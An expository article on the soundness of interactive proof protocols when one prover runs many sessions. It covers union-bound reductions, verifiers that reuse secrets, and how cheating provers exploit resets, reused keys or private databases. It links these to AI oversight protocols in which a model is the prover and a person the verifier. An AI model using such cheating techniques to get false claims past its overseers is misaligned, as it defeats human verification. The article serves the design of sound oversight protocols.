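# Soundness of proof protocols across many concurrent sessions run by one prover

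## What does soundness in one session promise?

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has to finish quickly, may toss coins, and at the end accepts or rejects. The prover may have far more computing power or know something the verifier does not, and the verifier has no reason to trust it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and it has since become a basic tool of cryptography. Parties who distrust each other use interactive proofs to identify themselves or to show that they have followed agreed rules. More recently, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) applies the idea to artificial intelligence, with an AI model as the prover and a person who cannot check all of the model's work as the verifier.

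One complete run of such a protocol, between a prover and a verifier on one statement, is a session. A protocol has to meet two conditions. Completeness means that when the statement is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept, always or nearly always. Soundness means that when the statement is false, no prover gets the verifier to accept except with some limited probability, whatever strategy it follows. The highest probability that any cheating prover can reach is the soundness error. In symbols, a protocol has soundness error at most δ if, for every false statement x and every prover strategy P*,

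Pr[the verifier accepts x after talking to P*] ≤ δ.

The probability comes from the verifier's coin tosses. The bound must hold for every cheating prover and every false statement, so it doesn't depend on how provers typically behave.

### A test with a one-bit challenge

A standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, give a protocol that lets a prover show that two graphs, G0 and G1, are isomorphic. One round goes as follows.

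1. The prover renames the points of G1 at random and sends the result, H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the outcome, 0 or 1.
3. The prover sends a renaming that turns the graph with that number into H.
4. The verifier carries out the renaming and accepts if it gets H.

A prover that knows how to turn G0 into G1 by renaming points can answer either challenge. Now suppose that the claim is false. For example, let G0 be four points joined in a row and G1 a central point joined to three others. Both have four points and three lines, but no renaming turns one into the other, so any graph H the prover sends can match at most one of them. A cheating prover can send a renamed copy of G0, which passes if the coin gives 0 but leaves the prover with no valid answer if the coin gives 1. An H that matches neither graph fails both challenges. The soundness error of one round is therefore exactly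 1/2.

Soundness here depends on the verifier's coin toss. Ribeiro points out in *Interactive proof systems and zero-knowledge proofs* that if the verifier always asked about G1, a cheating prover could send a renamed copy of G1 and pass every time. More generally, Goldreich (1994) observes in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* that a prover facing a verifier without randomness could work out all of the verifier's messages beforehand and send the whole conversation at once, so interaction would add nothing.

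Authors differ on how much error the definition should allow. Ribeiro and Goldreich both permit an error as high as 1/2, since repeating the test with fresh coins reduces it. Goldreich and colleagues require the error to be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the statement gets longer.

A soundness error of one in a million means that if a statement is false, the verifier accepts it with probability at most one in a million. The probability that an accepted statement is false is a different quantity, which also depends on how often the verifier receives false statements. If every statement it receives is false, then every statement it accepts is false, however small the soundness error.

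### Proofs, arguments and hidden coins

In the graph test, a cheating prover fails because the renaming it needs does not exist, so even unlimited computing power would not help it. A protocol with this property is called a proof. In an argument, soundness holds only against efficient provers, those whose running time is at most polynomial in the length of the statement. Goldreich and colleagues stress that fooling the verifier is then infeasible but not impossible.

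Designers accept the weaker guarantee because it allows more efficient protocols. Chen and colleagues build both kinds of protocol for computations that consult an outside source, such as human judgment, and whose output still holds if a small share of the source's answers are wrong. Their argument takes a constant number of rounds, while the number of rounds in their proofs grows with the depth of the computation. With the argument, however, the verifier has to rely on some mathematical problem being too hard for the prover to solve.

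Verifiers also differ in whether they hide any of their randomness. The verifier in the graph test is public-coin, meaning that it sends its coin toss as soon as it makes it and hides nothing. A private-coin verifier keeps some of its randomness hidden, as in the test for the opposite claim, that two graphs are *not* isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs, renames its points at random and sends the result, and the prover has to name the graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the renamed copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess, again with a 1/2 chance of being right. The verifier has to hide its choice because a prover that could see it would pass every time, even when the graphs are isomorphic.

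Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that for every private-coin protocol, some public-coin protocol proves the same statements with at most two more messages, so private coins do not enlarge the set of provable statements. But private coins give the verifier a secret that a prover may try to learn.

### Commitments, reductions and simulators

*The Round-Complexity of Black-Box Concurrent Zero-Knowledge* (Rosen, 2003) describes a commitment as the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. The sender fixes a value without showing it and can open it later. The receiver cannot read the value before then (the commitment is hiding), and the sender cannot open it to a different value (it is binding).

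Goldreich describes a test that uses this device. The prover claims that it can colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It shuffles the three colours and sends the verifier a commitment to the colour of each point. The verifier picks one line at random, the prover opens the commitments for its two ends, and the verifier accepts if the colours differ. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must fail this check. In a graph with 1,000 lines, the verifier may have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a cheating prover, so a single round can have a soundness error as high as 0.999.

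The same test shows how a reduction works. A reduction is a procedure that turns an attacker on one task into an attacker on another, which shows that the first task is at least as hard as the second. Suppose that some efficient prover always passed the colouring test on a graph with no valid colouring. After it sends its commitments, we ask it about one line. We then return it to the moment just after it sent them and ask about another line, repeating this until it has answered for every line. All the answers pass, but they cannot all come from one fixed set of colours, because that set would be a valid colouring. So the prover must have opened some commitment to two different colours. If no efficient attacker can do that, no such prover exists.

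Rewinding means returning the prover to an earlier state. In cryptography, it is usually a step in a security proof, which no verifier carries out in practice. But when the prover is an AI model, a verifier can rewind it by saving the model's state and restoring it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) builds its protocols on this ability.

Soundness protects the verifier, while zero knowledge protects the prover by ensuring that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. To prove zero knowledge, cryptographers construct a simulator, an algorithm that reproduces what the verifier would see without having the prover's secret. For the graph isomorphism test, the simulator chooses the bit first, renames the graph numbered by that bit to produce the copy H, and then writes down H, the bit and the renaming in the order the verifier would see them. The verifier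 could have done this alone, so it learns nothing more from the real conversation. A dishonest verifier might choose its bit after looking at H. The simulator then guesses the bit and, when it guesses wrong, rewinds the verifier and tries again, which takes two attempts per round on average.

A cheating prover who knew the challenge in advance could succeed just as the simulator does, so a protocol has to prevent this. Dwork, Naor and Sahai warn in *Concurrent Zero-Knowledge* that when one prover runs many sessions at once, the interactions remain proofs, and so remain sound, but may stop being zero-knowledge.

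In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it. Some proof protocols also give the verifier a public key and a secret key, which it keeps across sessions.

### Three ways to schedule sessions

Sessions are sequential when each one ends before the next begins, parallel when they advance in lockstep, and concurrent when the attacker, here the prover, can interleave their messages in any order. For example, three sessions of the graph isomorphism test, A, B and C, each have three messages: the prover's copy, the verifier's bit and the prover's answer.

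| Schedule | Order of the nine messages |
|---|---|
| Sequential | copy A, bit A, answer A, copy B, bit B, answer B, copy C, bit C, answer C |
| Parallel | copies A, B and C; then bits A, B and C; then answers A, B and C |
| Concurrent (one example) | copy A, bit A, copy B, bit B, copy C, bit C, answer C, answer B, answer A |

The schedule determines what the prover knows at each step. In parallel sessions, it must send all three copies before it sees any bit. In the concurrent example, it chooses copy C after seeing bits A and B, and it answers in session A after the other two sessions have ended. Three sessions of three messages each can interleave in 1,680 orders, and a guarantee for concurrent sessions has to hold for every one.

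The nested pattern in the last row was studied earlier in work on zero knowledge, where the verifier picks the order. Rosen explains the difficulty, which Dwork and colleagues first noticed. A simulator that rewinds an outer session loses its work on the sessions inside it. Each further layer at least doubles the work, so a straightforward simulator needs at least 2^*n* steps for *n* nested sessions. A security proof that works for one session can therefore fail when many sessions are scheduled this way.

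### One false acceptance, or a pass in every copy

Once there are many sessions, "the prover cheats successfully" can mean two different things.

Breaking soundness across many sessions may mean getting the verifier to accept at least one false statement. Micali and Reyzin use this definition in *Soundness in the Public-Key Model*. Their attacker can start new sessions as it goes and choose the statement for each. The definition suits cases where each session decides something by itself, such as a login, where an impostor needs to get in only once.

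Or it may mean that the prover passes every copy of the same test. Pass, Tseng and Wikström, in *On the Composition of Public-Coin Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, consider a verifier that runs *m* copies in parallel and accepts only if all *m* succeed. The copies serve a single decision, and the verifier runs them to lower the error.

With more sessions, a cheat is more likely to pass at least once but less likely to pass every time. A cheat that guesses independently in ten sessions of the graph test passes at least once with probability 1023/1024 and passes all ten with probability 1/1024. The protocol is therefore nearly useless if one false acceptance does the damage, but fairly reliable if the verifier requires ten passes. Reducing the error per session makes a false acceptance less likely, but adding sessions offsets some of that gain. With an error of 2^-40 per session and a million sessions,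 a cheat that guesses independently gets at least one false statement accepted with probability about one in 1.1 million, compared with one in 1.1 trillion for a single attempt.

These figures assume independent guesses. A single prover running all the sessions can coordinate them, for instance by making its failures coincide so that it also passes in several sessions together. Multiplying the single-session errors is then not automatically justified. If the verifier tosses fresh coins each time and has no secrets, the chance of at least one false acceptance is still at most the number of sessions times the error per session, because a prover in one session could imitate the other verifiers by itself.

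### Outside the definition

The single-session definition involves one prover, one verifier, one false statement and fresh coins. For arguments, Goldreich and colleagues also give the cheating prover auxiliary information, fixed before the protocol starts. This can include what the prover learned in sessions that have already ended, but not a message that arrives from another session during this one.

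The definition also doesn't cover a secret that the verifier reuses. Micali and Reyzin note that a prover might learn something about the verifier's secret key in one session and use it to cheat in the next. They also consider a prover that can reset the verifier and make it use the same coin tosses again. Such a prover could defeat the graph test by sending any copy, seeing which graph the verifier asks for, resetting the verifier, and then sending a copy of that graph.

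The definition of soundness for one session also leaves out other parties. Barak, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2006), in *Concurrent Non-Malleable Zero Knowledge*, study an attacker that controls some of the provers and some of the verifiers across many sessions. The attacker can use what an honest prover tells it in one session while it acts as prover in another. If the statement is true, passing on the honest prover's answers does not violate soundness, even when the verifier mistakes the attacker for someone else.

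## When do extra sessions give a cheating prover no new power?

If the verifier uses fresh coins in each session and has no secrets, the chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the number of sessions times the error per session. Micali and Reyzin outline a reduction that gives this bound.

### Guessing the session that breaks

Let P* be a cheating prover that opens at most *s* sessions, interleaves their messages as it likes, and gets at least one false statement accepted with probability *d*. It may choose each session's statement when it opens that session, based on what it has seen so far. Let δ be the soundness error of one session. A second prover, B, talks to the real verifier in a single session and uses P* as follows.

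1. B picks a number *i* between 1 and *s* at random and keeps it from P*.
2. B starts P*. Whenever P* opens a session other than the *i*-th, B tosses coins of its own and plays the verifier there, down to the decision to accept or reject.
3. When P* opens the *i*-th session, B makes the same claim to the real verifier. From then on, B passes P*'s messages in that session to the real verifier and passes the replies back.

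P* cannot tell the sessions that B plays from the real one, because all of them follow the same program with fresh coins. It therefore succeeds with its usual probability *d*, and nothing it does depends on *i*. Write *p*₁ for the probability that session 1 ends with a false statement accepted, *p*₂ for session 2, and so on. B succeeds if the session it picked is one of those that end this way, so its chance is

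(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₛ) / *s*.

The sum in the numerator is at least *d*, since P* gets a false statement accepted somewhere with probability *d*. B's chance is therefore at least *d*/*s*. But B is a prover in one session, and no such prover does better than δ. It follows that

*d* ≤ *s* · δ.

B needs no information about which statements are false or which session P* will break. The sum equals the average number of false statements the verifier accepts during the attack, so that average is also at most *s* · δ.

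The definition of soundness for one session fixes the false statement before the conversation starts, but P* may choose it in the middle of its attack. For proofs this makes no difference, because the verifier has not yet tossed its coins for the *i*-th session when P* opens it. Whatever has happened in the other sessions, the verifier accepts a false statement in this one with probability at most δ, so the average over all possible histories is also at most δ. For arguments, Chen and colleagues include this freedom in the definition by letting the cheating prover choose the statement.

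### The price of a million sessions

Suppose each session has a soundness error of 2^-40 and the prover runs 2^20 sessions (about a million). The chance of cheating successfully in at least one session is then at most 2^-20. Guessing independently in each session almost achieves this, so coordinating the sessions can improve that chance by at most about one part in two million.

A verifier that wants an overall error of 2^-40 across those sessions needs an error of 2^-60 in each. In the graph isomorphism test, that takes 60 rounds per session instead of 40. Each doubling of the number of sessions requires one more round per session. If the error per session is large, the bound becomes useless after a few sessions. A single round of the graph test has an error of 1/2, so the bound for two sessions is already 1.

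The number *s* has to include every attempt, even failed ones. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* describes an implementation with an error of about 2^-40 and compares it with Flock, an existing proof system in which the prover sends one message and a hash function supplies the challenges that a verifier would otherwise send. In Flock, a cheating prover can retry on its own machine until it gets challenges that suit it, and nobody sees the failures. With an error of 2^-40, it could expect to succeed after about 2^40 private attempts, so Flock's default settings aim to make cheating take about 2^128 steps. In the interactive version, the cheating prover gets one attempt per run and the verifier observes it, so an error of 2^-40 is small enough. The verifier can also refuse further sessions after a set number. The calculation for the rewinding protocol also assumes that the prover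 keeps no memory outside the state that the verifier restores when it rewinds.

For arguments, B's running time matters too, because δ covers only provers up to a certain running time. B runs P* once and plays at most *s* − 1 verifiers. If P* takes time *T* and one verifier takes time *t*, B takes about *T* + (*s* − 1)*t*, and the bound in full is

*d* ≤ *s* · δ(*T* + (*s* − 1)*t*),

where δ(·) is the highest success probability of a single-session prover with that running time. If *s*, *T* and *t* are all polynomial in the length of the statement, so is B's running time, and a negligible error multiplied by a polynomial number of sessions stays negligible. The extra work can be modest in practice. In the largest experiment in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, the verifier needs 1.9 milliseconds per session, so playing a million such verifiers one after another would take about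 33 minutes.

Nested schedules don't cause the exponential running time here that they cause for some zero-knowledge simulators. If the security proof of an argument rewinds the prover, it rewinds B in the one real session. The sessions that B runs internally run again with it, so the proof never has to rewind them separately.

### What the verifier must be like

The reduction works only if the verifier has no long-term secret, uses fresh randomness in each session, keeps no state between sessions, and follows a program that B can simulate.

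Hidden coins alone don't break this argument. In the test for graphs that are not isomorphic, B can secretly pick a graph in each session it plays, just as the real verifier does. But the argument fails if the verifier uses the same secret key in every session, because B doesn't have the key and so cannot play the other verifiers.

Reusing coins is just as damaging. Suppose the verifier runs 40 rounds of the graph isomorphism test in each session but sends the same 40 bits every time. A single session still has an error of 2^-40. But if the verifier plays every session to the end, the prover learns all 40 bits in the first session, even if it fails that session, and can then pass every later one. A prover that can reset the verifier gets the same advantage.

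Memory can break the reduction even when it holds no secret. An auditor might check 40 entries in a new client's accounts, but only five once the client has passed ten audits. A client can then behave honestly ten times and cheat in the eleventh session, where the guarantee for a new client no longer applies. Other kinds of memory are harmless. The verifier in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* can read the description of a computation once, store an encoding of it and use it in every later session. Since the encoding depends only on the public description and never changes in response to a session, B can compute it too.

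Imitation gets harder when the verifier consults someone or something else. Chen and colleagues model human judgment, or a database such as the web, as an oracle, which is a function that the prover and the verifier can both query without seeing how it works. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* states explicitly that the oracle's answer to a question never depends on earlier questions and that a cheating prover can query the same oracle. Under these conditions the reduction works, because B can ask the oracle the other verifiers' questions itself. In the largest experiment, the verifier asks about 80 questions per session, so B would ask about 84 million to play a million verifiers. The number doesn't matter for a proof, which is sound however many questions the prover asks, but for an argument the questions add to B's running time.

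A person may not meet the first condition. People remember earlier questions, get tired and change their minds, so B's 84 million side questions could change the person's answers in the real session. B would then no longer reproduce the situation in which P* succeeds.

With a private database, B cannot query it, and the bound can fail badly. Suppose a prover submits a ledger of 1,000 entries and claims that fewer than half of them are wrong. The verifier has a private list of the correct values for 40 entries, chosen at random once and used in every session. If the ledger doesn't match the list, the verifier rejects it and names one wrong entry. A prover with 500 wrong entries passes its first session with probability below 2^-40. After each rejection, it corrects the named entry and falsifies another. Every rejection reveals one more of the 40 checked entries, so by its 41st session at the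 latest, the prover gets a ledger with 500 wrong entries accepted. The formula *s* · δ would put the chance of this at no more than about one in 27 billion. The private list has the same effect as a reused secret key.

If the verifier chose a new random sample for each session and looked up the correct values in a public record, B could do the same, and the bound would hold again.

### True statements that do not fit together

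The bound *s* · δ limits how often the verifier accepts a false statement, but it gives no protection if the verifier accepts only true statements and then combines them into a false one.

In this example, there are three points, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and a single line joins 1 and 3. A valid colouring must give points 1 and 3 different colours. In one session, the prover shows that some valid colouring gives points 1 and 2 the same colour, for instance red, red, blue. In another, it shows that some valid colouring gives points 2 and 3 the same colour, for instance red, blue, blue. Both statements are true, and an honest prover can prove each one. But no valid colouring does both, because points 1 and 3 would then have the same colour. A verifier that concludes from the two sessions that a single valid colouring does both is wrong, even if the soundness error in each session is zero.

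The statements "some *w* satisfies A" and "some *w* satisfies B" can both be true even if no single *w* satisfies both. The prover may use a different *w* for each.

To rule this out, the prover has to fix *w* before the sessions begin. In the example, it could commit to one colour for each point and then prove both claims about the committed colours. If the commitments cannot be opened in two ways, they determine a single colouring, which must violate at least one of the claims. The verifier accepts in the session for that claim with probability at most δ, so it accepts the combined claim with probability at most δ too.

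The same problem arises when a verifier checks a long computation in pieces. One subproof might show that the input leads to certain intermediate results, and another that certain intermediate results lead to the final output. Together they prove that the input leads to the output only if the intermediate results are the same in both.

### How a checksum holds a chain of proofs together

Chen and colleagues faced this difficulty when they designed a proof for long computations in which an AI model consults an oracle. They require the output to stay correct even if a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. This property, which they call robustness, lets the verifier check a sample of the answers instead of all of them.

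Suppose a model reviews a long contract and asks a lawyer about it in two stages. Level-one questions are about single clauses, and level-two questions are about combinations of clauses that the model chooses based on the level-one answers. Let Q1 and Q2 be the correct lists of questions and answers at levels one and two.

The protocol relies on proximity proofs, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list. These proofs give a weaker guarantee than ordinary ones, because a verifier that accepts can be confident only that some list close to the one it sampled satisfies the claim. They also require the list to be fixed before the verifier picks its sample. The first design of the protocol had three subproofs.

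- The output proof shows that Q1 and Q2 lead to the claimed output. The verifier asks the prover for a few entries from both lists.
- The link proof shows that the level-two questions in this sample follow from the input and Q1. The verifier asks for a few more entries from Q1.
- The base proof shows that all the sampled level-one questions follow from the input. It involves no oracle answers, so an ordinary interactive proof will do.

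The verifier also puts every sampled question to the oracle and compares the answer with the prover's.

This design fails at the link proof, which shows only that the sampled level-two questions follow from *some* list close to Q1. The output of the whole computation is robust, but the step from Q1 to the level-two questions need not be. For example, if the wording of every level-two question depended on whether the number of "yes" answers at level one was odd or even, changing one answer would change them all. Different lists close to Q1 can thus produce completely different versions of Q2. The prover can choose among these versions after it learns which entries the verifier wants to see, so the output proof no longer has the fixed list it needs.

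A list of 1,000 entries has more than 10^23 versions that differ from it in exactly ten places, even if each entry allows only one alternative. An error of 2^-40 for each fixed version gives no useful bound if the prover can pick among them after seeing the verifier's choices.

Chen and colleagues repair the protocol by having the prover send a checksum of each list, a short string computed from the list, before the subproofs start. The output proof and the link proof must then also show that the lists they use have these checksums. Two different lists never share a checksum if both are within *r* changes of the same third list.

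This property comes from error-correcting codes. The checksum of a list *m* is *Hm*, where *H* is a matrix that never maps a nonzero string with 2*r* or fewer nonzero entries to zero. Two lists within *r* changes of a third differ from each other in at most 2*r* places. If they have the same checksum, *H* maps their difference to zero, so the difference must be zero and the lists are identical. For a list of 1,000 bits and up to ten changes, the construction needs a 200-bit checksum. The protocol's checksums are longer because they cover the text of the questions as well as the answers.

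Many lists share any given 200-bit checksum, so the checksum fixes the list only together with a proof that the list is close to one that is already fixed. The soundness proof supplies such a list at each level, starting from the input.

1. The base proof and the oracle checks force the sampled level-one entries to agree with Q1. The input and the oracle determine Q1, so the prover has no influence over it.
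2. The link proof therefore runs on a fixed list. It shows that the sampled level-two questions follow from a list close to Q1 with the checksum that the prover sent. Only one list can meet both conditions.
3. That list determines all the level-two questions, and the oracle determines their answers. The prover's sampled level-two entries must therefore agree with one particular list, which the prover settled when it sent the checksums.
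4. The output proof now runs on fixed lists as well. It shows that lists close to these, again with the right checksums, lead to the claimed output.

The prover may have put a few wrong answers in the lists, but the protocol limits their total share to ε, so by robustness the true computation gives the same output. The verifier accepts a false claim only if one of the subproofs fails.

Once the lists are fixed, the errors add up. To keep the overall error below 2^-40 with two levels, Chen and colleagues run each of the three subproofs at an error of 2^-42, for a total of three quarters of 2^-40. The checksums add no error because their special property always holds. The protocol needs one proximity proof per level, so adding levels increases the number of rounds and oracle queries.

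Their argument for the same task avoids this growth by fixing all the levels at once with a hash tree. A hash tree compresses a long list into one short value and lets the prover open single entries later. Because the value is short, many lists share it. The statement "some list with this hash value leads to the claimed output" may therefore be true even when the output is wrong, because of a list that nobody could find in practice, and ordinary soundness would not protect against this.

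Chen and colleagues therefore use an argument of knowledge, which lets them, in the security proof, rewind any prover that passes and extract an actual list from it. If the prover later opens an entry that differs from the extracted list, it has produced two valid openings of the same hash value, which an efficient prover can do only with negligible probability. The verifier opens 2/ε randomly chosen entries and checks them with the oracle. If more than a fraction ε of the answers on the extracted list are wrong, the sample misses all of them with probability at most about 0.14.

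In this version, the number of questions to the oracle doesn't depend on the number of levels. However, the theorem guarantees only that the soundness error is at most 1/2, so the bound *s* · δ already reaches 1 for two sessions. The verifier would have to lower the error by repetition before relying on the argument across many sessions.

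## What can a prover learn when the verifier reuses a secret?

The bound *s* · δ assumes that the prover can imitate the other sessions by itself. It cannot do this if the verifier uses the same secret key in every session, and anything one session reveals about the key may help the prover cheat in another. Designers accept this risk because reusing a key lets some protocols finish in fewer rounds and lets a weak computer check long computations with little work.

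### Registered keys and four kinds of attacker

In the bare public-key model, each verifier publishes a public key before any session begins and keeps the matching secret key. Ran Canetti, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced the model in 2000. Micali and Reyzin point out that no authority has to check the keys or confirm who owns them.

The keys are meant to protect the prover. Without setup, no protocol with a fixed number of rounds and a black-box simulator can stay zero-knowledge across interleaved sessions, except for trivial statements. A black-box simulator only exchanges messages with the verifier and rewinds it, without looking at its program. With registered keys, a fixed number of rounds is enough. In the original protocol, the verifier first proves that it knows its secret key. The simulator rewinds the verifier during this proof to extract the key, then uses it to produce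 a convincing conversation without the prover's secret.

A cheating prover that learned the key could do the same for a false statement. A prover with unlimited computing power could work out the secret key from the public one, so the protocols that Micali and Reyzin examine are arguments and not proofs.

How much an efficient prover can learn about the verifier's secret key depends on how it may arrange its sessions, so Micali and Reyzin define four notions of soundness. In all four, the verifier creates its keys once, and the attacker sees the public key and chooses its statements as it goes along. A protocol satisfies a notion if the attacker described for it in the table has only a negligible probability of getting a false statement accepted.

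| Notion | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|
| One-time soundness | Run many sessions one after another, but try each statement only once |
| Sequential soundness | Run many sessions one after another and try the same statement again |
| Concurrent soundness | Keep many sessions open and interleave their messages |
| Resettable soundness | Interleave sessions and also reset the verifier, so that it reuses its coin tosses |

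Concurrent soundness implies sequential soundness, which implies one-time soundness. One-time soundness is useful if the verifier can refuse second attempts, for instance by keeping a list of the statements that provers have failed to prove. When the verifier has no secret, the three notions are equivalent, because the prover can imitate the other sessions itself.

### Three protocols that fail one step later

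To show that the four notions differ, Micali and Reyzin take a protocol that satisfies one of them and add a few messages at the start. An honest prover sends fixed values in these messages, ignores the replies, and then runs the original protocol. A cheating prover can use the added messages to get accepted early, but only if it has the powers of the next attacker in the table.

The protocol that separates one-time from sequential soundness uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know its secret seed. The verifier keeps the seed *s* in its secret key. The added messages on a statement *x* are as follows.

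1. The prover sends a string β.
2. The verifier computes the function's value F*ₛ*(*x*). If β equals this value, the verifier accepts at once. Otherwise it sends F*ₛ*(*x*) to the prover, and the original protocol begins.

A cheating prover opens a session on a false statement *x*, sends any string, receives F*ₛ*(*x*) and abandons the session. It then opens a second session on the same statement and sends F*ₛ*(*x*), and the verifier accepts. If the prover may try each statement only once, this value doesn't help it, because a new statement has a new value and the prover's chance of guessing a 128-bit value is 2^-128.

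Micali and Reyzin use digital signatures to separate sequential from concurrent soundness. The verifier signs messages with a secret signing key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key.

1. The prover sends a message M.
2. The verifier returns its signature on M, together with a new random message M′.
3. The prover sends a string. If this is a valid signature on M′, the verifier accepts at once. Otherwise the original protocol begins.

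The attack needs two open sessions, A and B. In session A, the prover sends the message 0 and receives the random message M′. It leaves session A open, starts session B and sends M′ there as its own message. The verifier signs it, as the protocol requires. The prover then submits this signature in session A, and the verifier accepts.

A prover that must finish each session before starting the next cannot do this, because the verifier chooses M′ only after the prover has used its one signature request in that session. An earlier signature helps only if the verifier picks a message it has already signed. Otherwise the prover would have to forge a signature. After a million sessions with 128-bit messages, the chance of a repeat in the next session is about 2^-108.

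The third protocol needs no key. The prover sends a string β, and the verifier takes a random string α from its coin tosses for the session. The verifier accepts if the strings are equal; otherwise, it reveals α and the original protocol begins. A concurrent attacker must send β before learning anything about that session's α. An attacker that can reset the verifier sends any string, learns α, restarts the verifier with the same coins, and sends α as β. This example also works for proofs and requires no unproven assumption, whereas the pseudorandom function and the signatures require functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

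Nobody would build a verifier with these extra messages, but a similar weakness appears in a protocol that Micali and Reyzin designed to save rounds. The protocol uses one-message zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on a random string that both parties can see. A false statement has a valid proof for only a negligible share of the possible strings. The parties agree on the string and complete the protocol in three messages.

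1. The prover sends a random string σP.
2. The verifier computes a string σV from its secret key and the statement. It sends σV with a proof that it has computed the string correctly.
3. The prover combines the two strings bit by bit (by exclusive or) into σ and sends a proof of its statement relative to σ.

The first time the prover tries a false statement, it has to choose σP without knowing σV. The combined string is then effectively random, and almost certainly no valid proof exists for it. But σV depends only on the key and the statement, so it is the same when the prover tries that statement again. After one failed session, the prover can run the simulator of the one-message proof, which outputs a string σ* and a fake proof that fits it. In the second session, the prover sends the exclusive or of σ* and σV as σP. The combined string is then σ*, and the verifier accepts the fake proof.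 The protocol therefore has one-time soundness but not sequential soundness.

### Why the original protocol's proof does not extend to parallel sessions

The protocol of Canetti and colleagues is sequentially sound, but Micali and Reyzin explain why its security proof fails for concurrent sessions. The verifier first proves that it knows its secret key by running *k* parallel copies of a three-message test, in which the verifier sends a commitment, the prover sends a one-bit challenge, and the verifier responds. A verifier that doesn't know the key passes all *k* copies with probability about 2^-*k*.

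The security proof is a reduction that turns a successful cheating prover into an algorithm for a hard problem. This algorithm doesn't have the verifier's secret key, so it has to fake the verifier's opening proof. The best known method is to guess the *k* challenge bits, prepare commitments that fit the guess, and rewind the prover whenever the guess is wrong. This takes about 2^*k* attempts. The designers therefore assume that the hard problem takes far more steps than that to solve, for instance more than 2^(3*k*), a technique called complexity leveraging. An algorithm that solves the problem in about 2^*k* steps would contradict this assumption, so the cheating prover cannot exist.

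When sessions run sequentially, the algorithm can fake the opening proofs one at a time, so *s* sessions take about *s* · 2^*k* work. But a prover that runs *L* sessions in parallel sends all *Lk* challenge bits together. The algorithm has to guess all of them correctly in the same attempt, so it needs about 2^(*Lk*) attempts.

With *k* = 40, the hard problem is assumed to require more than 2^120 steps. The algorithm needs about 2^40 attempts for one session, 2^80 for two and 2^160 for four. With four sessions, it takes longer than the problem is assumed to require, so its success doesn't contradict the hardness assumption. A stronger assumption would only increase the number of sessions needed to reach this limit, since the attacker chooses *L* after the designers have fixed *k* and the problem.

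The soundness proof stops working at four sessions, but this doesn't establish that a prover can cheat there, and Micali and Reyzin say only that the protocol is probably not concurrently sound. There is a known attack on a related protocol. *Concurrent Knowledge Extraction in Public-Key Models* (Yao, Yung and Zhao, 2014) discusses a public-key version of a well-known protocol by Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir. The verifier's public key consists of two values, and the verifier proves that it knows the secret behind one of them. The prover then shows that it knows either a justification for its own claim or the secret behind one of the two values. This version is not concurrently sound, because a cheating prover can use the verifier's proof in one session to complete its own proof in another.

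### Concurrent soundness in four rounds

*Constant-Round Resettable Zero Knowledge with Concurrent Soundness in the Bare Public-Key Model* (Di Crescenzo, Persiano and Visconti, 2004) avoids the exponential growth with a four-message protocol that gives the security proof another way to act as the verifier.

1. The verifier encrypts a random string under its own public key and sends the result, along with the first message of a proof.
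2. The prover sends a random string of its own, the second message of the proof, and a puzzle. To make the puzzle, it applies a function that is hard to invert to a secret value, which is the solution.
3. The verifier completes its proof, which shows that it knows *either* its secret key *or* the solution to the puzzle. It also reveals its random string and the coin tosses it used to encrypt it.
4. The prover combines the two strings and sends a one-message zero-knowledge proof of its statement relative to the combination.

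The real verifier uses its secret key to complete the proof in the third message. The algorithm in the security proof doesn't have the key, but it can solve the puzzle by trying every possible solution. The third message hides whether the sender used the key or the puzzle solution, so the cheating prover cannot distinguish the algorithm from the real verifier. The algorithm never has to guess a challenge or rewind the prover.

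Its work therefore grows only in proportion to the number of sessions. With 40-bit puzzles, one session takes up to 2^40 steps, and a million sessions take up to about 2^60. The designers choose puzzles small enough that breaking the encryption would take much longer. As in the original protocol, they must assume that the encryption resists attackers with far more than polynomial running time.

Micali and Reyzin prove that a protocol needs at least four rounds to combine concurrent soundness with black-box zero knowledge, except for statements that the verifier could efficiently decide without help. Alwen, Persiano and Visconti, in *Impossibility and Feasibility Results for Zero Knowledge with Public Keys*, rule out three rounds even for sequential soundness if the protocol has to stay zero-knowledge in concurrent sessions. Designers who want three rounds can accept one-time soundness or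 limit the use of each key. Micali and Reyzin introduced the second option in *Min-Round Resettable Zero-Knowledge in the Public-Key Model* (2001). Their protocol is concurrently sound if the verifier uses each key no more than a fixed polynomial number of times, so the verifier has to keep a reliable count of its sessions.

Theorem 6 in Micali and Reyzin's paper on soundness stated that four rounds are enough for both sequential soundness and resettable zero knowledge, which protects a prover even from a verifier that can reset the prover. The paper now opens with a notice that the theorem is "not known to be true". Alessandra Scafuro and Ivan Visconti's *On round-optimal zero knowledge in the bare public-key model* (2012) identified the gap about ten years after the theorem was published and proposed a new four-round protocol that is concurrently sound.

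The problems they found are in the simulators that earlier work, including the 2004 protocol, used to prove zero knowledge, which puts the prover's protection in doubt, not the verifier's. The 2004 protocol's method of solving puzzles concerns soundness, but the 2012 protocol is the safer choice for a designer who needs both soundness and zero knowledge. Yung and Zhao (2007) report in *Concurrent Knowledge Extraction in the Public-Key Model* that the proofs of concurrent soundness for two other constructions were also flawed and that later papers repaired them.

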